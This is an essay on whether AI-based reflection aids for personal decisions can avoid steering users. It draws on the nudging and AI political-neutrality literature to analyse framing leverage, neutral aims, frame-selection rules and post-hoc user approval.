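The best-known version is in *Libertarian Paternalism*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003). They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers choose. She could arrange it to make customers best off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. They doubt that anyone would advocate the random or harmful arrangements.

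Thaler and Sunstein's main real example is retirement saving. In one study, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when new staff were enrolled in a savings plan unless they opted out. An employer needs some rule for people who never return the form, and either rule affects how many save. Thaler and Sunstein argue that requiring everyone to choose doesn't avoid this influence, because it also changes enrolment and forces a decision on people who would rather not make one. In a longer article, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) start by observing that people's preferences are often "unclear and ill-formed". This is close to the idea of constructed preferences, so the argument applies directly to reflection aids.

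Sunstein (2024) applies this idea to AI in *Brave New World?*, which describes "Choice Engines" that ask people about themselves and then suggest a laptop, a car or a pension. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that such systems can respect people's autonomy while making up for their biases and lack of information. The University of Zurich's UBS Center (2026) reports on his argument and concludes that choice architecture always exists, so the question is who designs it and for whose benefit.

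Others accept the premises but draw a much weaker conclusion. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), a study of AI coaching meant to help people recognise bias, finds "no 'neutral' way" to design a social AI and infers from this only that designers should make their norms explicit.

Sunstein accepts that a Choice Engine may not be paternalistic if it only gives people a menu of options. His example of moderate paternalism includes asking "are you sure you want to?" before someone picks a poor plan. An aid that asked our job-seeker this only when they leaned towards staying would fit his example of moderate paternalism, even if it never recommended moving.

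### Some influence, but how much?

Every aid to reflection almost certainly selects what to present. Even a blank page with the heading "My decision" suggests that there is a decision to make and that one person will make it. Any selection plausibly influences some users, but we can't infer from this how many it influences or how strongly.

Suppose an aid can open with any of several frames, and *p*(*f*) is the share of users who decide to move when it opens with frame *f*. The designer's leverage over the result is

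$$L = \max_f p(f) - \min_f p(f).$$

If 60% of users move after an opening about work and 40% after one about the relationship, the leverage is 20 percentage points. With another aid, which covers both topics before asking which way the user leans, the figures might be 52% and 48%. Both aids influence people, but the choice of opening matters five times as much in the first. Its designer can't excuse the whole gap by pointing out that some gap was inevitable. The measure covers only frames that somebody has tested, so it can't prove that the leverage is small.

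The step from influencing people to choosing the best influence is weaker still. Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if its makers chose it with the goal of influencing people for their own good. Later they write that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable", but a policy can have such effects without that goal. An employer who picks a default because it saves paperwork will affect how many people enrol without trying to improve anybody's life. Thaler and Sunstein therefore need a further reason for aiming at these effects, beyond showing that they are unavoidable.

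The cafeteria director has that reason because nearly everyone agrees that obesity is bad for people. She would look negligent if she knew this and arranged the food at random. There is no similar agreement about whether our job-seeker should move, so a designer who picks an opening at random isn't ignoring anything they know about the right answer.

*Choice Architecture*, by Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, lists options for the director beyond the three above, including trying to get children to pick the foods "they would choose on their own". That standard is appealing for a reflection aid too, but it has no clear meaning when a child's choice depends on the order of the foods or a job-seeker's choice depends on the questions asked.

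In an essay on the ethics of nudging, Sunstein says that it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such but reasonable to object to particular nudges. So if an aid opens with work because a recruitment company pays for it, a user can accept that some framing is inevitable and still object to that opening, because others were available.

### Aiming at an outcome

The philosophers Hausman and Welch made the best-known objection in 2010, in passages that Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They contrast rational persuasion, which uses facts and valid arguments, with "shaping", which takes advantage of flaws such as inattention. Shaping leaves people's options open but gives them less control over their own deliberation. Hausman and Welch suggest that a government might threaten liberty more by using subliminal television messages to get people to brush their teeth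 than by punishing drivers for not wearing seat belts. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine still chooses to wear it.

They accept that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. They also approve of measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without pushing people towards either option. But they insist that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people would have been just as biased without it.

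Suppose two companies make AI aids for reflection, and both aids ask about work first. One company listed its topics alphabetically, so "career" came before "relationship". The other put work first because it wants more people to move. Users have the same conversation with either aid, but on Hausman and Welch's view, only the second company is imposing its will.

The company that used alphabetical order can rely on this defence only until it tests its aid. After that, if it could easily change the order and doesn't, the slant counts as the company's own. The same is true of a leaning the aid picked up in training. The company may still have a good reason to keep the order, but it now has to explain that reason.

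Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, goes further and argues that designers may consider what they are promoting because they can't avoid contributing to people's choices. Whether they contribute to some behaviour is often legitimately theirs to decide, so they can decline without overruling anybody's judgment. This seems right for a supermarket manager who would rather not display cigarettes by the till. It also gives the designer of an aid good reason to act if one opening leads people to resign before they have a written offer.

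Even if framing is unavoidable, that doesn't justify arranging the questions to make more people move. The makers of a reflection aid have told users that it will leave the answer to them, whereas a cafeteria makes no such promise about lunch. A designer who tries to steer users toward a particular answer breaks that promise, even if Pedersen is right that shaping choices is often permissible.

Designers can still steer users who do the reasoning themselves. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudged people can still reason well, and that this is itself a danger because designers can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job may answer five questions about their ambitions and reason sensibly from those answers to taking it. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI in extended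 reality, concludes from the debate on nudging that whether a nudge is manipulative depends less on whether framing is inevitable than on how the nudge works and whether people can see which way it pushes.

In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) thinks the underlying worry is about power. People are under "alien control" when somebody can influence their lives in ways they don't control. He borrows Philip Pettit's example of someone who wants to eat less sugar and gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet, but can get it back with a day's notice. The partner interferes with that person's choices without imposing on them. Schmidt argues that governments can nudge acceptably if they are transparent and under democratic control. Users don't vote on how a company's chatbot behaves, so they need a way to end its influence themselves, as the person in Pettit's example can. Our job-seeker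 could ask an aid to challenge them whenever they talk themselves out of a risk, and later tell it to stop.

### Neutral in what sense?

A selection can be neutral in some senses but not in others. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and his view that nobody could achieve all three at once. The table applies this distinction to reflection aids.

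| Kind of neutrality | What it asks of a designer | Does the inevitability argument rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Don't change how likely users are to reach each conclusion | Yes |
| Aim | Don't choose anything in order to favour a conclusion | No |
| Procedure | Choose by a rule that doesn't depend on which conclusion is better | No, though the rule will reflect some values |

Rawls called neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible", and it would also be a bad goal. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers training a model until talking to it has no effect on how people vote. Such a model would have to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, so it might hide important facts or even lie. A career aid trained this way would have to avoid mentioning remote work whenever that might change the user's mind.

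Designers can have neutral aims even if framing is unavoidable, but this neutrality is hard to check. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent. That is a reason to ask for records and tests as well as good intentions, but it doesn't show that every designer has a hidden aim.

Fisher and colleagues have other reasons for thinking that complete political neutrality is impossible. A position midway between left and right is itself a political position, and doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. People's biases enter models through training data and ratings, and a model whose answers are balanced on average can still give a slanted answer. But Fisher and colleagues agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways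 to approximate it.

| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | It says something related without answering | A stray fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
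| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It ignores individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | Its developer documents its biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases coexist | Users may get contradictory answers |

Most reflection aids already attempt reasonable pluralism. An aid that refused to help would leave the job-seeker with whatever the recruiter told them, much as inaction in politics favours the stronger side. An aid can't be both uniformly neutral, treating everyone the same, and reflectively neutral, mirroring each user's leaning. The eight techniques therefore don't all approximate the same ideal, and designers who claim to be approximately neutral should say in what sense.

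Fisher and colleagues also tested models from that period, and the results show how important it is to decide which questions have more than one reasonable answer. They thought questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserved a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases. An aid could make the same mistake by offering two views on whether the job-seeker must honour a signed contract. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a flowchart, developed through expert interviews, that is meant to handle such differences by classifying each prompt before applying a standard to the response.

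Stray proposes judging neutrality by approval. People on each side of an issue say whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that both sides share. If 80% of one side and 30% of the other approve of one answer, while 55% of each side approve of a second, Stray would choose the second. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large human evaluation of this idea, found that answers with arguments from both sides most often scored highest.

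A career aid could adapt this by asking people who moved for work, and people who turned down offers that required moving, whether its questions represented their reasons fairly. The designer would still have to decide who counts as a side, as Stray acknowledges. People who moved for a partner's job should count as one. The method can't replace a split-ballot test, because it measures whether people feel fairly represented, not what the questions lead users to do.

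### Rules for choosing a frame

A designer who has reduced the aid's leverage as far as possible may still have to open with either work or the relationship. Tossing a coin for each user would prevent the designer from aiming at an answer and stop the same slant from reaching everybody. A shared slant matters more in a chatbot than in a cafeteria. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging combined with large-scale AI could become "a subtle but sweeping form of digital rhetoric". If a million people consulted an aid about moving, an opening that shifted decisions by six percentage points would change 60,000 of them in the same direction. But as in a poll, randomising balances the slant only across the whole group. Each user is still exposed to the influence of one opening, and may not like a coin toss helping to decide where they live. The designer also still chooses the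 two possible openings.

An aid could use both frames by showing "What would you regret not trying?" next to "What would you regret leaving?" The job-seeker would at least see two ways to approach the decision. People may still anchor on whichever question they read first, and showing twelve questions side by side would confuse them more than it would help.

Keeping to the user's own words reduces the designer's influence on the framing but may increase somebody else's. If the job-seeker calls the offer "an exciting next step", they may have picked up the phrase from the recruiter's email. If so, an aid that repeats it reinforces the recruiter's framing. The aid could use the phrase once and then ask how the job-seeker's partner would describe the offer.

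Designers can't use the rule "prefer the frame that makes reversal easiest" to decide in advance which topic to put first, because either choice may be hard to reverse. If the job-seeker turns the offer down on Friday, the company may have hired someone else by Monday. If they accept, they can move back later, but their partner may have given up his job by then. The rule is more useful as a reason to ask certain questions, such as whether the job-seeker could rent a room for three months before their partner gives notice. It is also a reason to build an aid that lets users return to any topic and start again in reverse order.

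Designers can also choose a good to pursue and tell users what it is. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that AI should have some "prosocial drives" without promoting a particular moral view. He thinks an AI could sometimes nudge people in ways that are better for them by their own standards. Wiblin objected that many people would find this disturbing, especially if the model's values came from people with very different philosophical commitments.

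If someone is considering a job that requires moving, an aid with a prosocial drive would probably ask how their partner feels about it, and most couples would be glad it did. But someone who wants the job partly to get away from a controlling partner needs a different question. Stating the aim in advance is more honest than hiding it, though disclosure often does little to weaken a default. If the stated aim is to get people to move, the designer should describe the aid as a persuader.

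### Approval after the fact

Designers could instead use whichever frame people endorse afterwards. This rule is attractive because it leaves the judgment to users. But it is circular if the AI has helped shape the people who later judge it, as may happen with Forethought's proposed coach.

Imagine that a company starts half its users with work and half with the relationship, surveys them after a year and gets these results.

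| Where people began | Would begin with work | Would begin with the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 80% | 20% |
| The relationship | 25% | 75% |

The company could have used either opening for everyone and reported that most users approved. The comparison shows that users' approval depends on which opening they get, so that approval gives no reason to prefer either one. If 70% of both groups had preferred to begin with the relationship, the company would have a much better reason to begin there.

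Thaler and Sunstein noticed the same problem with giving people what the majority would choose, since the majority's choice may depend on the default. They think the rule still works where most people would choose the same thing regardless of the default. They also suggest picking the default that the fewest people opt out of. This suggestion is less convincing, because they attribute much of the power of defaults to inertia, and inertia would keep people in a bad default too.

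Designers may not be able to escape the circle by working out what users would want without the aid's influence. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), objects to a similar standard in Thaler and Sunstein's later work, which judges nudges by people's "purified" preferences. Behavioural economics finds that people have no stable ranking of their options, so there may be nothing to purify. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* also criticises the assumption that each person has an inner rational agent who would choose consistently without errors of reasoning. These criticisms are strongest for users who are torn, who are also the users an aid influences most.

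A Choice Engine steers people towards what they would supposedly choose without bias, using its own definition of bias. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, warns that as people follow this advice, their preferences could come to resemble the engine's model of them, making the advice seem increasingly accurate. This is a prediction about years of use, and the essay's evidence concerns skills such as schoolwork and programming, not values. A reflection aid also leaves more of the judging to the user than a Choice Engine does. Still, someone who uses the same aid for every big decision could gradually adopt its standards for what counts as a good reason.

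Users' disapproval of a reflection aid is stronger evidence than their approval, because the aid may have produced the approval. If users say that its questions were unfair even after it helped to form their views, the designer should take that seriously.

### Deciding without an aid

A designer who can't find a satisfactory rule could choose not to build the aid, but other influences would still frame our job-seeker's decision. The recruiter has described the new city, a friend who moved last year is enthusiastic, their mother wants them nearby, and habit inclines them to stay. As Sunstein says, customs, markets and even the weather nudge people, so everyone's choices are already framed before they use an aid.

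This is a fair reply to people who judge an aid against perfect neutrality. An aid that mentions the partner's unhappiness at work may be adding something everyone else left out. Schmidt similarly argues that democratically controlled government nudges can limit companies' uncontrolled power to nudge people.

But ordinary influences have some advantages over a reflection aid. The job-seeker knows that the recruiter earns a commission and that their mother would miss them, and can discount what each says. Friends and relatives also disagree with one another, whereas one popular chatbot could push many people the same way. And a product that promises to leave the answer to the user should meet a higher standard than being less slanted than a recruiter.

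Researchers can test the comparison. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned about 2,000 adults in Britain and 2,000 in the United States to make decisions with no language model or with one of three versions, including a "reflective" one. A similar trial for career decisions could follow people for a year and also ask their partners about the result. It could show whether people with the aid knew more about their options and whether its influence all went in one direction, but it wouldn't show which decisions were right.

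### What designers may do

If influence is unavoidable, designers can't answer a complaint by saying that their aid is neutral and the user alone made the decision. Users also can't fairly complain just because an aid influenced them. A fair complaint has to be more specific, for example that the designer could easily have reduced the influence, or aimed for a particular answer after promising to leave the question open.

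Under this argument, designers may still have an aid emphasise points that nearly every job-seeker would want to know, such as that an offer expires on Friday or that they should read the contract before resigning. The aid can do this without favouring moving or staying, although it will change some people's decisions. Designers may also correct a slant they have measured, provided they don't replace it with one they prefer.

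To justify steering people towards a better career or a closer relationship, a designer needs a separate argument that they know what is better for those people and have their permission to pursue it. An adviser might have both the knowledge and the permission if a user has explained their situation and asked for a recommendation. The designer of a reflection aid has told users that it won't recommend an answer, and so lacks that permission even when right about what is better for them.

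Designers also owe users reasons for the frames they choose. They should be able to tell our job-seeker why the aid opened with work, which other openings they tried and how much difference those made. The aid had to open with some topic, but that doesn't explain why they chose work.
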